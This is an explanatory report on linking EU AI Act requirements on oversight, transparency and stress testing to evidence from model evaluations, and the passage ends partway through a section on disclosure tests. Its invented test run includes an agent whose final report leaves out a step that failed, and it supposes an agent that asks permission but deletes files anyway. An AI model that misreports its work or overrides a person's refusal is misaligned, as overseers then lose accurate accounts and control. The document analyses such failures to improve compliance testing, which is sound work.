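# Linking legal requirements for AI to evidence from model evaluations: human oversight, transparency and stress testing

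## What the rules require and what evaluations record

Laws and codes on artificial intelligence (AI) require companies to keep their systems open to human control, explain them to the organisations that use them, keep records of their operation and test them under difficult conditions. Some of the evidence that a company has done so has to come from observing how the system behaves, usually through an evaluation, which is a planned test of an AI model or system under stated conditions. Developers, government institutes and academic groups run evaluations mostly to answer their own questions, so somebody has to work out afterwards which legal duty, if any, a result is relevant to.

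The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and instruments elsewhere each impose their own duties. A first example is the AI Act's human oversight rule, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as software that ranks job applicants. Point 4(e) of the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the person overseeing such a system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Suppose a tester asks an AI agent, a model that can act on files and accounts through software tools, to sort 500 job applications into folders. Halfway through, the tester types an instruction to stop, and the agent replies that it has stopped.

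This result is mildly encouraging about the agent, but it does not show that the requirement is met. It comes from a single trial, in which the agent complied with a typed request. A model could ignore such a request, so it may not count as a stop procedure. Nobody checked the folders, so applications may have been lost or duplicated when the agent stopped. The tester also knew in advance when to intervene, whereas a busy recruiter might not notice that anything was wrong.

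A requirement is something a law, code or standard obliges a provider or user of AI to achieve or show. A run is one execution of an evaluation task from start to finish, and the tester has only one. Behavioural evidence is what the agent said and did during the run, as opposed to evidence about the model's internal workings. An evidence table links each requirement to a test, what the testers observed, the claim this supports and what remains unshown, which would be the longest column for the stop button.

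### Who owes the duty

The Act assigns duties by role. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, repeats the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act, a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". For example, an employer that buys a CV-ranking tool is a deployer, the firm selling the tool is the provider of a high-risk system, and the developer of the language model inside it is a model provider. Firms that fine-tune somebody else's model do not automatically take on all of the model provider's obligations, according to the European Commission's *General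 FAQ*.

Most published evaluations test models, while the oversight and robustness rules apply to systems. The same model can be used in many products with different tools and instructions. The Act does provide a way for model test results to reach a system's documentation. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the model's supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. Article 11 then requires the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which is where an evaluation result would enter the legal file.

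### The duties on high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically in logs over their lifetime. The logs should help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and should help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. An inspector can check much of this by examining the software, without testing how the model behaves.

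Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Providers meet much of this duty through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might change them. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. This information goes to the deployer, and Article 13 does not entitle a job applicant ranked by the system to any of it.

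Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, and their strength should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4 then sets out what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- 4(a): understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
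- 4(b): stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- 4(c): interpret the output correctly;
- 4(d): decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- 4(e): intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Every item on this list describes a person's ability. A model's behaviour can help or hinder that person, but no test of the model alone could show that 4(b) is met, because 4(b) concerns the overseer's state of mind. The deployer is therefore partly responsible, and under Article 26 it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

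Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds resilience to errors and faults, and protection against attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes). Neither text defines "appropriate" numerically. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions. A single evaluation run cannot show that a system performs "consistently", because that requires comparing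 several results.

Compliance work on Article 15 can also proceed with very little behavioural evidence. One item on the yes/no checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A "yes" confirms a control, meaning a procedure, document or safeguard whose existence someone can check, but does not show what the reports found. Under the amending regulation, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, whatever an AI evaluation might find.

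### Disclosure and adversarial testing

Article 50 applies to chatbots, generators of synthetic content and a few other kinds of system, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. According to the European Commission, deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The chatbot notice is probably the easiest duty in the Act to check, because a tester only has to see whether it appears, though the surrounding website may display it instead of the model. The marks are harder to test. The European Commission expects them to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and testing their robustness would require trying to remove them.

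Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm posed by the most capable models. According to the text reproduced in *Article 55* by the compliance firm Prighter, these providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or misbehave, to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

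Here the law requires the evaluation itself. A laboratory that tests its model properly and documents a bad result has still performed the evaluation, although it then has to deal with the risk. Article 14 instead requires that a person can oversee the system, and a test is only evidence of that. It is therefore a mistake for an evidence table to treat "we ran the test" as equally good support for both Articles.

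### Which duties apply now

The high-risk rules were to start applying on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone systems. These are the systems in the Act's Annex III, for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, delays with standards and national authorities had made the August date unworkable. The regulation moved the dates but did not change the wording of Articles 12 to 15 and 55.

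| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | Transparency and instructions for deployers | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Human oversight | Provider, and deployer for the measures left to it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
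| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 50 | Notice of AI interaction; machine-readable marks | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market |
| 50 | Disclosure of deepfakes, emotion recognition and certain texts | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| 55 | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

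As of December 2026, Articles 50 and 55 bind companies, but Articles 12 to 15 are not yet binding. The law firm White & Case stresses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay covers only Chapter III, the part of the Act on high-risk systems. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes.

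A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. The recital on this point does not address whether switching to a newer language model counts as such a change. Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as a general deadline for systems that public authorities use, but the date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market and looks more like the end of the grace period for those systems.

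The requirements may also change for some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Machinery is already handled separately under its own regulation.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify what makes an evaluation good, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) gives some guidance. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to analysing each systemic risk they identify through model evaluations, model-independent information, modelling and estimating the risk, and monitoring after release. They also commit to sending the AI Office a report on the model before they put it on the market.

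Appendix 3 of the Code calls for those evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary scientific usage, a test has internal validity if its result comes from what the testers think they are measuring, and not from a bug or a badly worded task. External validity means the result holds outside the test conditions. Reproducibility means repeating the test in the same way gives a consistent result. The run with the 500 applications has not yet met any of these criteria, because the agent might have stopped when it ran out of files, the real recruitment software might use different tools, and nobody has repeated the run.

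Signing the Code does not prove compliance. The Code describes adherence as falling short of "conclusive evidence", and the amending regulation confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, under which authorities would assume compliance unless someone showed otherwise. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under Article 55, those that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. These provisions do not extend to Articles 12 to 15. The Code does not require the Appendix 3 criteria to be used to judge evidence about a high-risk system, though using them seems sensible.

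One of the Act's own bans now depends partly on reproducibility. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If that is not the system's purpose, the ban on selling it applies only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A tester who obtained such an image only once would have grounds for concern but would not yet have shown that the outcome was reproducible.

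### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out for high-risk systems. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, systems that meet the standard are presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight are not ready.

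The original plan was for Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, as described in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a project listing from Serbia's standards institute. The version that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. It contains requirements on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the records, and detecting possible substantial modifications. Its cover states that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. It also relies on other unfinished documents, including an international standard on AI system logging that had just reached its final-draft stage in June. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that month that neither prEN 18229-1 nor the international standard was final.

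Human oversight has moved to Part 3, which the German institute DIN lists as a draft dated September 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It is less clear where transparency is now covered. In March, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) still described Part 3 as covering both transparency and oversight, but the German title and summary mention only oversight. Anyone filling in the requirement column for Article 13 or 14 today has to work mainly from the wording of the Act, including "sufficiently transparent" and "effectively overseen", and decide what would meet it.

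## How to build an evidence table, row by row

In this invented example, a software firm is about to sell an AI agent that closes recruitment rounds for employers, and we assume that the Act classes the system as high-risk. The firm's testers run the agent once, on a copy of a finished round with 60 application files, 8 of them duplicates. The agent has to delete the duplicates permanently, move the other 52 files to an archive, mark each candidate as closed in a database and write a final report. The testers have locked one database entry so the agent cannot change it, and midway through the run they disconnect the file storage for 90 seconds.

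The agent asks for approval before it deletes the duplicates, and a tester approves. When the storage goes down, the agent waits, tries again and finishes moving the files. At the locked entry it gets an error and carries on with the next candidate. Its final report lists the steps it completed but omits the entry it failed to change.

A compliance officer in a hurry might write this up as follows.

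| Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Agent asks for approval | Met |
| Article 13, transparency | Agent writes a final report | Met |
| Article 15, robustness | Agent survived an outage | Met |

One run is not enough to mark any of these rows "met". The worst result of the test is also hard to see in the transparency row, because the agent did write a report, though an incomplete one.

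Commercial products make similar mistakes. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that offer to assess an AI system against the Act, and analysed 48 reports from eight of them. The reports commonly gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, or what the tool was assessing. The reports' recommendations often repeated the legal duty without specifying who should do what. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create "a false sense of compliance".

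A better table needs more columns. The tester fills in the first five before the run and leaves them alone afterwards.

| Column | What to write | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The exact legal wording, with article, paragraph and point | Before the run |
| Single duty | One thing that has to be true, in plain words | Before the run |
| Who or what | The model, system, overseer or organisation that must satisfy it | Before the run |
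| Observable sign | Something a tester can see or count | Before the run |
| Test and pass criterion | The task, the conditions and the result that counts as a pass | Before the run |
| Observation | What happened, out of how many attempts, under which conditions | After the run |
| Claim and support | The narrowest claim that the observation supports, and how strongly | After the run |
| Still unshown | What the duty requires that nobody has observed | After the run |

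### From the clause to a single duty

Copying out the clause word for word helps because people easily lose or add duties when they paraphrase. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation and drafts requirements for it based on the Act. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of the drafts and approved of nearly all of them, but one expert objected that two drafts used the priority "must" where the Act had not stated an obligation. Both drafts came from provisions that are optional or apply only under certain conditions. This is much easier to notice when the legal text is next to the draft.

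Many clauses also contain several duties. TERE4AI's database divides Article 10(2), which concerns training data, into ten duties. Only two drafts were unclear to most of the experts. Both covered Article 13, and they were the longest in the sample, at 297 and 353 words. One expert recommended "splitting into verifiable sub-requirements".

For the approval request in the invented run, the closest clause is probably Article 14(4)(d). It covers four abilities: declining to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. An employer can ignore a ranking of candidates, but nobody can reverse a permanent deletion, so a person must have the chance to override the agent before it deletes anything. The clause therefore needs several rows. Whether the word "or" lets a provider offer only one of the four abilities is a legal question that can't be settled in the table, but the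 table's author should record which reading they chose.

Treating a request for approval before a deletion as evidence for Article 14(4)(d) is an interpretation that a regulator might not share. In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 does not mention approval requests. The closest provision is paragraph 5, which requires at least two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

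### Who or what has to satisfy the duty

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides a much more detailed mapping than the compliance checkers do. It groups the Act's duties under 11 requirements, divides these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities. It labels each activity as a control or a test and gives it one or more targets: data, model, processes or final product.

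These labels show where behavioural evidence is missing. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and ensuring that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. None is a test in which somebody watches a person try to oversee the system. The four targets also leave out the overseer, whose abilities are the subject of Article 14(4).

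An evidence table should list the overseer in a separate row from the model and the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods for that row, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works in practice.

The distinction between model and system also matters, because a result may be due to the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. If the harness blocks every deletion until somebody clicks "approve", the invented run shows how the harness behaves but provides very little evidence about the model's own caution.

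### Choosing a sign that measures the duty

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats establishing this as one of the first steps of an evaluation. Evaluators should define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims they can make later. They should state which aspects they leave out, explain why the chosen tasks and metrics fit the definition, and measure each component separately.

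The guide covers automatically graded tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It does not cover agent evaluations, adversarial testing or how to interpret results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. Someone testing an office agent can use its advice on definitions, but the guide does not explain what the result means for Article 14.

An agent that asks for approval before every trivial step would also pass a test of whether it asks before deleting, but a manager who receives 200 requests will probably stop reading them. The tester should therefore count unnecessary requests too, and keep that count separate from the number of deletions the agent asked about.

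Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, show how badly benchmark questions can fit a legal category. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. The language model put 9,502 questions under the ability to process several kinds of media, such as images and sound, but most of them contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. It put another 813 under misalignment with human intent, but these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model being tested could answer all 813 correctly and still ignore its user's instructions.

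No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model can evade human oversight. A table based on them would need "not tested" in that row, however high the model scored elsewhere. Other evaluations may test for it, since these six mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and bias.

Logs can mislead in the same way. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audited records from a private agent system called Praxa AI. One column appeared to record how long each tool call took, and its 99th percentile was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or almost 25 days. But the column also contained the age of calls that the user's device had abandoned, and the software had capped values at the field's maximum. Among completed calls that the server had timed, the 99th percentile was about 38 seconds.

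### Fixing the test before the run

Someone who reads a run can easily find something the agent did well and decide afterwards that this was the point of the test. The International Network therefore recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiment before it starts. A draft from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, reflects some of the same thinking. ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, describes the draft as a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives.

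The pass criterion has to include any exceptions. Creadore and Woakz found a report on 139 test cases with zero "gating failures", meaning failures that would block a software update. But 27 of the cases had failed because of gaps that the developers already knew about and had exempted. Exempting known gaps may be a sensible way to decide whether to release an update, but "0 failures" would be misleading in an evidence table. All 63 of the older cases passed, compared with 49 of the other 76. The tests checked only which tools the software would offer to a model, and did not call one.

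In the invented example, the testers wrote three criteria in advance. The agent must ask before deleting and wait for an answer. The final report must name the locked entry. After the outage, the archive must contain each of the 52 files exactly once, without help from the testers. If the testers had noticed the missing entry only by chance, they could still have recorded it, but they should have marked it as unplanned.

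### Recording what happened

Every observation needs a denominator. "The agent asked for approval" should become "the agent asked before 1 of 1 permanent deletions, in 1 run". If the agent had deleted the duplicates in eight separate steps and asked each time, the record would be "8 of 8 permanent deletions, in 1 run". Those eight requests would be much weaker evidence than eight requests in separate runs, because they would share the same instructions and conversation.

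The test conditions belong in the same cell or in a file it refers to. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. A model's answers can vary even with the setting meant to remove randomness. Published disclosure templates for evaluations contain more fields, but another team would need at least these to repeat the test.

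The testers should also state whether their evidence came from a transcript, a state record or both. A transcript records what the model said during a run, including the actions it reported. A state record shows what changed in the files, databases or accounts that the model could act on. The transcript contains the model's request and the tester's reply, but only the state record can show that the model deleted nothing in between.

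This column should not contain plans or instructions. Buscemi and colleagues applied their mapping to an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, in an ongoing project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. One entry in their table is a plan for future interfaces to indicate when the AI is active, and another is an instruction to the company to define who authorises deployment. The stress-testing entry records that the developers evaluated baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, but does not give the result. According to the manual override entry, engineers and operators can override the system during development, but Article 14 concerns the period when the system is in use. These entries may all be useful in a compliance plan, but to serve as evidence, the stress-testing entry needs a result and the override entry needs a test under conditions of use.

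### A scale of support

The tester then grades the support for each claim.

| Grade | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | What the testers observed conflicts with the claim |
| Not tested | Nobody ran a test, or the test did not measure the duty |
| Observed once | One run is consistent with the claim |
| Estimated with an interval | Several runs give a rate with a confidence interval |
| Replicated by others | A separate team repeated the test and got a consistent result |

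A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. You can calculate one from just three runs, but it will be very wide.

The grade applies to a claim and should never be attached to a whole Article. A single omission contradicts the claim that the agent's report lists every failed step, but not the claim that it usually does, because one run is weak evidence of what usually happens.

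The grades describe the amount of evidence, so a higher grade does not mean a better agent. Suppose another agent asks for approval in 12 of 20 runs. Its row would get the grade "estimated with an interval", which is higher than the office agent's "observed once", even though skipping approval in 8 of 20 runs is alarming. The table therefore has to show the rate beside the grade. Replication does not fix a badly chosen sign either, since ten teams can repeat the same irrelevant test.

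Creadore and Woakz published their audit with a ledger that grades claims as verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established or rejected. They explain that "not established" describes the limits of the audit and is not a finding that an ability is absent. The same applies to "not tested" in the evidence table.

One of their cases shows why a claim has to be worded before it is graded. The developers had tried a method of shortening an agent's conversation history so that later calls to the model would need less text. In the single trial on record, the input to the next call fell from 10,695 to 600 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), a reduction of 94.39%. But the call that did the shortening also used tokens. Across both calls, the input fell from 21,305 to 11,390 tokens, a reduction of 46.54%. Both calculations are correct, but Creadore and Woakz class total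 cost savings as not established because the figures leave out the rest of the conversation and possibly other charges.

The ledger's top grade, "verified", could be confusing in a legal file. Creadore and Woakz can give it to a claim once they have checked the calculation, even if nobody has repeated the underlying experiment. A reader who sees only the grade might assume that somebody has repeated it. The label "observed once" is harder to misread, though less impressive.

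### The three rows, rewritten

Here are the rows for the invented run again. The clauses are shortened to fit, and the columns run down the page.

| | Oversight | Transparency | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Article 14(4)(d): overseer can "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Article 13: deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Article 15: resilience to errors and faults |
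| Single duty | A person can prevent a permanent deletion | A person can find out which steps failed | An outage does not lose or duplicate files |
| Who or what | System and overseer | System | System |
| Observable sign | Agent asks first and deletes nothing before the answer | Failed steps appear in the final report | Each file is in the archive once |
| Test and pass criterion | One planned deletion; pass if the agent asks and waits | One locked entry; pass if the report names it | 90-second storage outage; pass if all 52 files are archived once, without help |
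| Observation | 1 run: asked and waited before 1 of 1 deletions | 1 run: reported 0 of 1 failed steps | 1 run: archived 52 of 52 files once after 1 outage |
| Claim and support | The agent asked before deleting in this run: observed once | The report lists every failed step: contradicted | The system recovered from this outage: observed once |
| Still unshown | What happens after a refusal; other irreversible actions; whether a manager would read the request | How often reports omit failures; whether the logs or screen would reveal them | Longer outages; an outage during deletion; corrupted data; failure of other tools |

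The most important gap in the oversight row is that the tester approved the deletion. An agent that asks permission but deletes the files whatever the answer would have produced the same result, so the next run should include a refusal.

The firm may still comply with Article 13 even if the transparency row is marked "Contradicted". The screen might show the database error in red, or the instructions might tell employers to check the log. But the firm can no longer write in those instructions that the final report lists every failed step. That observation is quite useful to the firm, and the badly written table left it out.

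The omission is also relevant to the overseer's ability to detect anomalies under Article 14(4)(a). The tester can enter it in a second row for that requirement, with a note that both rows rely on the same run so that readers don't count it as two failures.

The three rows concern different duties, so their results can't be added up to call the agent two-thirds compliant. Surviving an outage does not compensate for an incomplete report. Whether the firm has met a duty depends on all the rows for that duty and on a legal judgement about what is enough.

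### Checking the mapping

The table's author may have linked an observation to the wrong duty or overstated what it supports. Two other people can check for these errors by reading the clause, duty and observation in each row and marking the row as supported or unsupported, without seeing the author's grade or each other's answers.

Suppose that they judge 40 rows and agree on 34, which is 85%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they were guessing. If each marks half the rows as supported, they would both say "supported" a quarter of the time by chance and both say "unsupported" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this part:

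kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Prandi and colleagues call their model's agreement with human labels for capabilities "substantial" at a kappa of 0.75, and 0.70 would also count as substantial by the same convention. The figure is rough because there are only 40 rows, and its 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.92 by a standard approximation. The two readers should still discuss the six rows they disagreed on, because any of them could concern an important duty.

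Legal experts do not always reach this level. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 generated excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one Article of the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two judges and with ordered scores. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the variation came from two annotators, one consistently harsh and the other lenient, and alpha rose to 0.786 without them.

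A low value can therefore mean that the readers have different standards, in which case a few worked examples may help. It can also mean that the duty is vague, or that the row still contains two duties and each reader judged a different one. If the disagreements cluster around one clause, its wording is the likely cause, and the author should write down the competing interpretations instead of pressing the readers to agree.

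A low kappa sometimes means very little. Suppose the two readers again agree on 34 of 40 rows, but each marks 36 as supported. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, even though the number of disagreements has not changed. The table has too few unsupported rows to judge whether the readers can recognise one.

In the TERE4AI study, pairs of experts agreed 91 to 93% of the time on each criterion about whether a draft deserved a high rating. But alpha was −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness, because almost every score was a 4 or a 5 and some experts habitually gave one or the other. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also had a language model rate the drafts for correctness. Its ratings matched the majority of experts on all 37 drafts, but so would those of a judge that gave every draft a high rating.

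It makes sense to slip in a few deliberately bad rows, such as "Article 14: met", to see whether readers reject them. Their results should be reported separately, since they would otherwise inflate the agreement on the real rows.

High agreement between two readers does not prove that the mapping is right, because they may share a misunderstanding. Prandi and colleagues used a language model whose labels agreed well with their human labels, yet it put thousands of text-only questions in the category for handling several kinds of media.

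Readers who see only the finished rows cannot notice that one is missing. The experts in the TERE4AI study judged each draft against the provisions it cited, but not whether it had left any out. Somebody therefore has to go through the law clause by clause and look for the row that matches each one. Any duty without a row should get one marked "not tested".

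## The case for turning legal requirements into standard tests

A firm that builds its evidence table carefully still chooses its own tests. Suppose one firm tests whether its recruitment agent asks before deleting files. A competitor with a similar agent reads Article 14(4)(d) as requiring that an employer can switch off automatic ranking, so its testers find the switch in the settings menu and record a pass. Both firms report their results honestly and cite the same clause, but an employer can't use their tables to tell which product is easier to override.

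A regulator would struggle too, because the Act doesn't specify a test for this clause and the standard that might do so is still a draft. A firm that chooses both the interpretation and the test can describe almost any practice as compliant, and it has a commercial reason to prefer tests it expects to pass. Buscemi and colleagues think a central risk of the Act is that organisations, sectors and member states will check the same obligation in materially different ways.

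Shared tests would reduce this freedom. They would fix the task and the scoring before any firm saw its own result, much as preregistration does for a single experiment. Small firms would not have to pay to invent their own tests. Outside researchers could also find faults in a public test and propose repairs, which they can't do for a private one. Parts of the law already encourage standardisation, since Article 55 requires standardised protocols and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

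Supporters of standard tests only need to show that an imperfect common measure is more useful than dozens of private ones. They don't have to believe that a test score settles a legal question. The best way to judge their claim is to look at what happened when people tried to build a common measure.

### COMPL-AI, from principle to score

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the AI Act into tests for large language models. They worked at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI. At the launch, INSAIT (2024) quoted a European Commission spokesperson who welcomed the project as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements".

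Guldimann and colleagues started from six ethical principles in Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text, and searched the Act for obligations that fit each one. They pooled the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and labelled each rule so that providers could pick out those that apply to their product. They then restated the obligations as properties of language models that researchers already study. This produced 18 technical requirements, 12 of which have at least one benchmark. Most of the others consist of forms or summaries, such as a form for calculating the energy used in training.

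| Principle | Example of a legal basis | Technical requirement | Example of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None used | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 15 and 55 | Robustness and predictability | Exam questions with typos or changes of dialect |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 53 | No copyright infringement | Completing passages from copyrighted books |
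| Transparency | Article 50 | Disclosure of AI presence | Questions about whether the model is human |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Annex IV | Absence of discrimination | Whether income predictions depend on a person's sex |
| Social and environmental well-being | Recital 75 | Harmful content and toxicity | Prompts that invite toxic replies |

One of the robustness benchmarks illustrates the last step. It takes 500 multiple-choice exam questions and alters them in ten ways, for example by adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. The score is the model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that gets 60% of the originals and 57% of the altered questions right scores 0.95. The score measures how stable the answers are, so a model that is often wrong can still score highly.

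Another benchmark for the same requirement uses film reviews with small edits that reverse the reviewer's opinion, and tests whether the model detects the change. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.98 on the altered exam questions but only 0.12 on the film reviews, and averaged 0.53 over the five robustness benchmarks. A company that wanted to use the model to sort customer complaints would need to know about the low score on film reviews.

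Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on nine open models and three that were available only through their companies' own services. They averaged the benchmark scores for each requirement, then the requirement scores for each principle, and then the principle scores, with equal weights at each step because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and the lowest was 0.72. All 12 models are now several generations old, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the problems with the averages would affect any newer suite built in the same way.

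GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score was 0.71, which is the average of four requirements:

(0.89 for capabilities + 0.98 for interpretability + 0.97 for disclosure + 0 for traceability) / 4 = 0.71

The zero is for watermarking, a way to add the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires on generated content. No model in the study had a watermark that Guldimann and colleagues could test. The capabilities score comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding. In this average, coding skill partly makes up for a missing legal safeguard, although Article 50 does not allow that trade-off.

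The averages also obscure missing data. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.64 for transparency, apparently behind GPT-4 Turbo, but its average covers only three requirements because it had no interpretability score. On those same three, GPT-4 Turbo would score 0.62, slightly below Claude 3 Opus. A common suite is supposed to make models comparable, but the order of these two depends on which tests their developers' interfaces allowed.

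All 12 models scored 1.00 for privacy and between 0.98 and 1.00 for copyright. Guldimann and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they had to guess which books and email addresses a model might have memorised, and they call both benchmarks largely ineffective. Even so, these two results make up the whole privacy score, which is a fifth of each model's overall score. An evidence table should list both results as "not tested".

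Guldimann and colleagues conclude that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers published too little about training. They also say they cannot judge compliance from benchmark scores until official standards exist. Others have been less careful with the scores. Joosting's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models* reports that LatticeFlow later used the suite to flag "critical compliance gaps" in two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

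### The disclosure row

The Article 50(1) duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI ought to be one of the easiest to standardise. Guldimann and colleagues tested whether models do this with 74 yes/no questions generated by ChatGPT. Some were direct and others were misleading, such as "Can you verify your human status?" A model's score is the share of questions to which it replied that it was not human.

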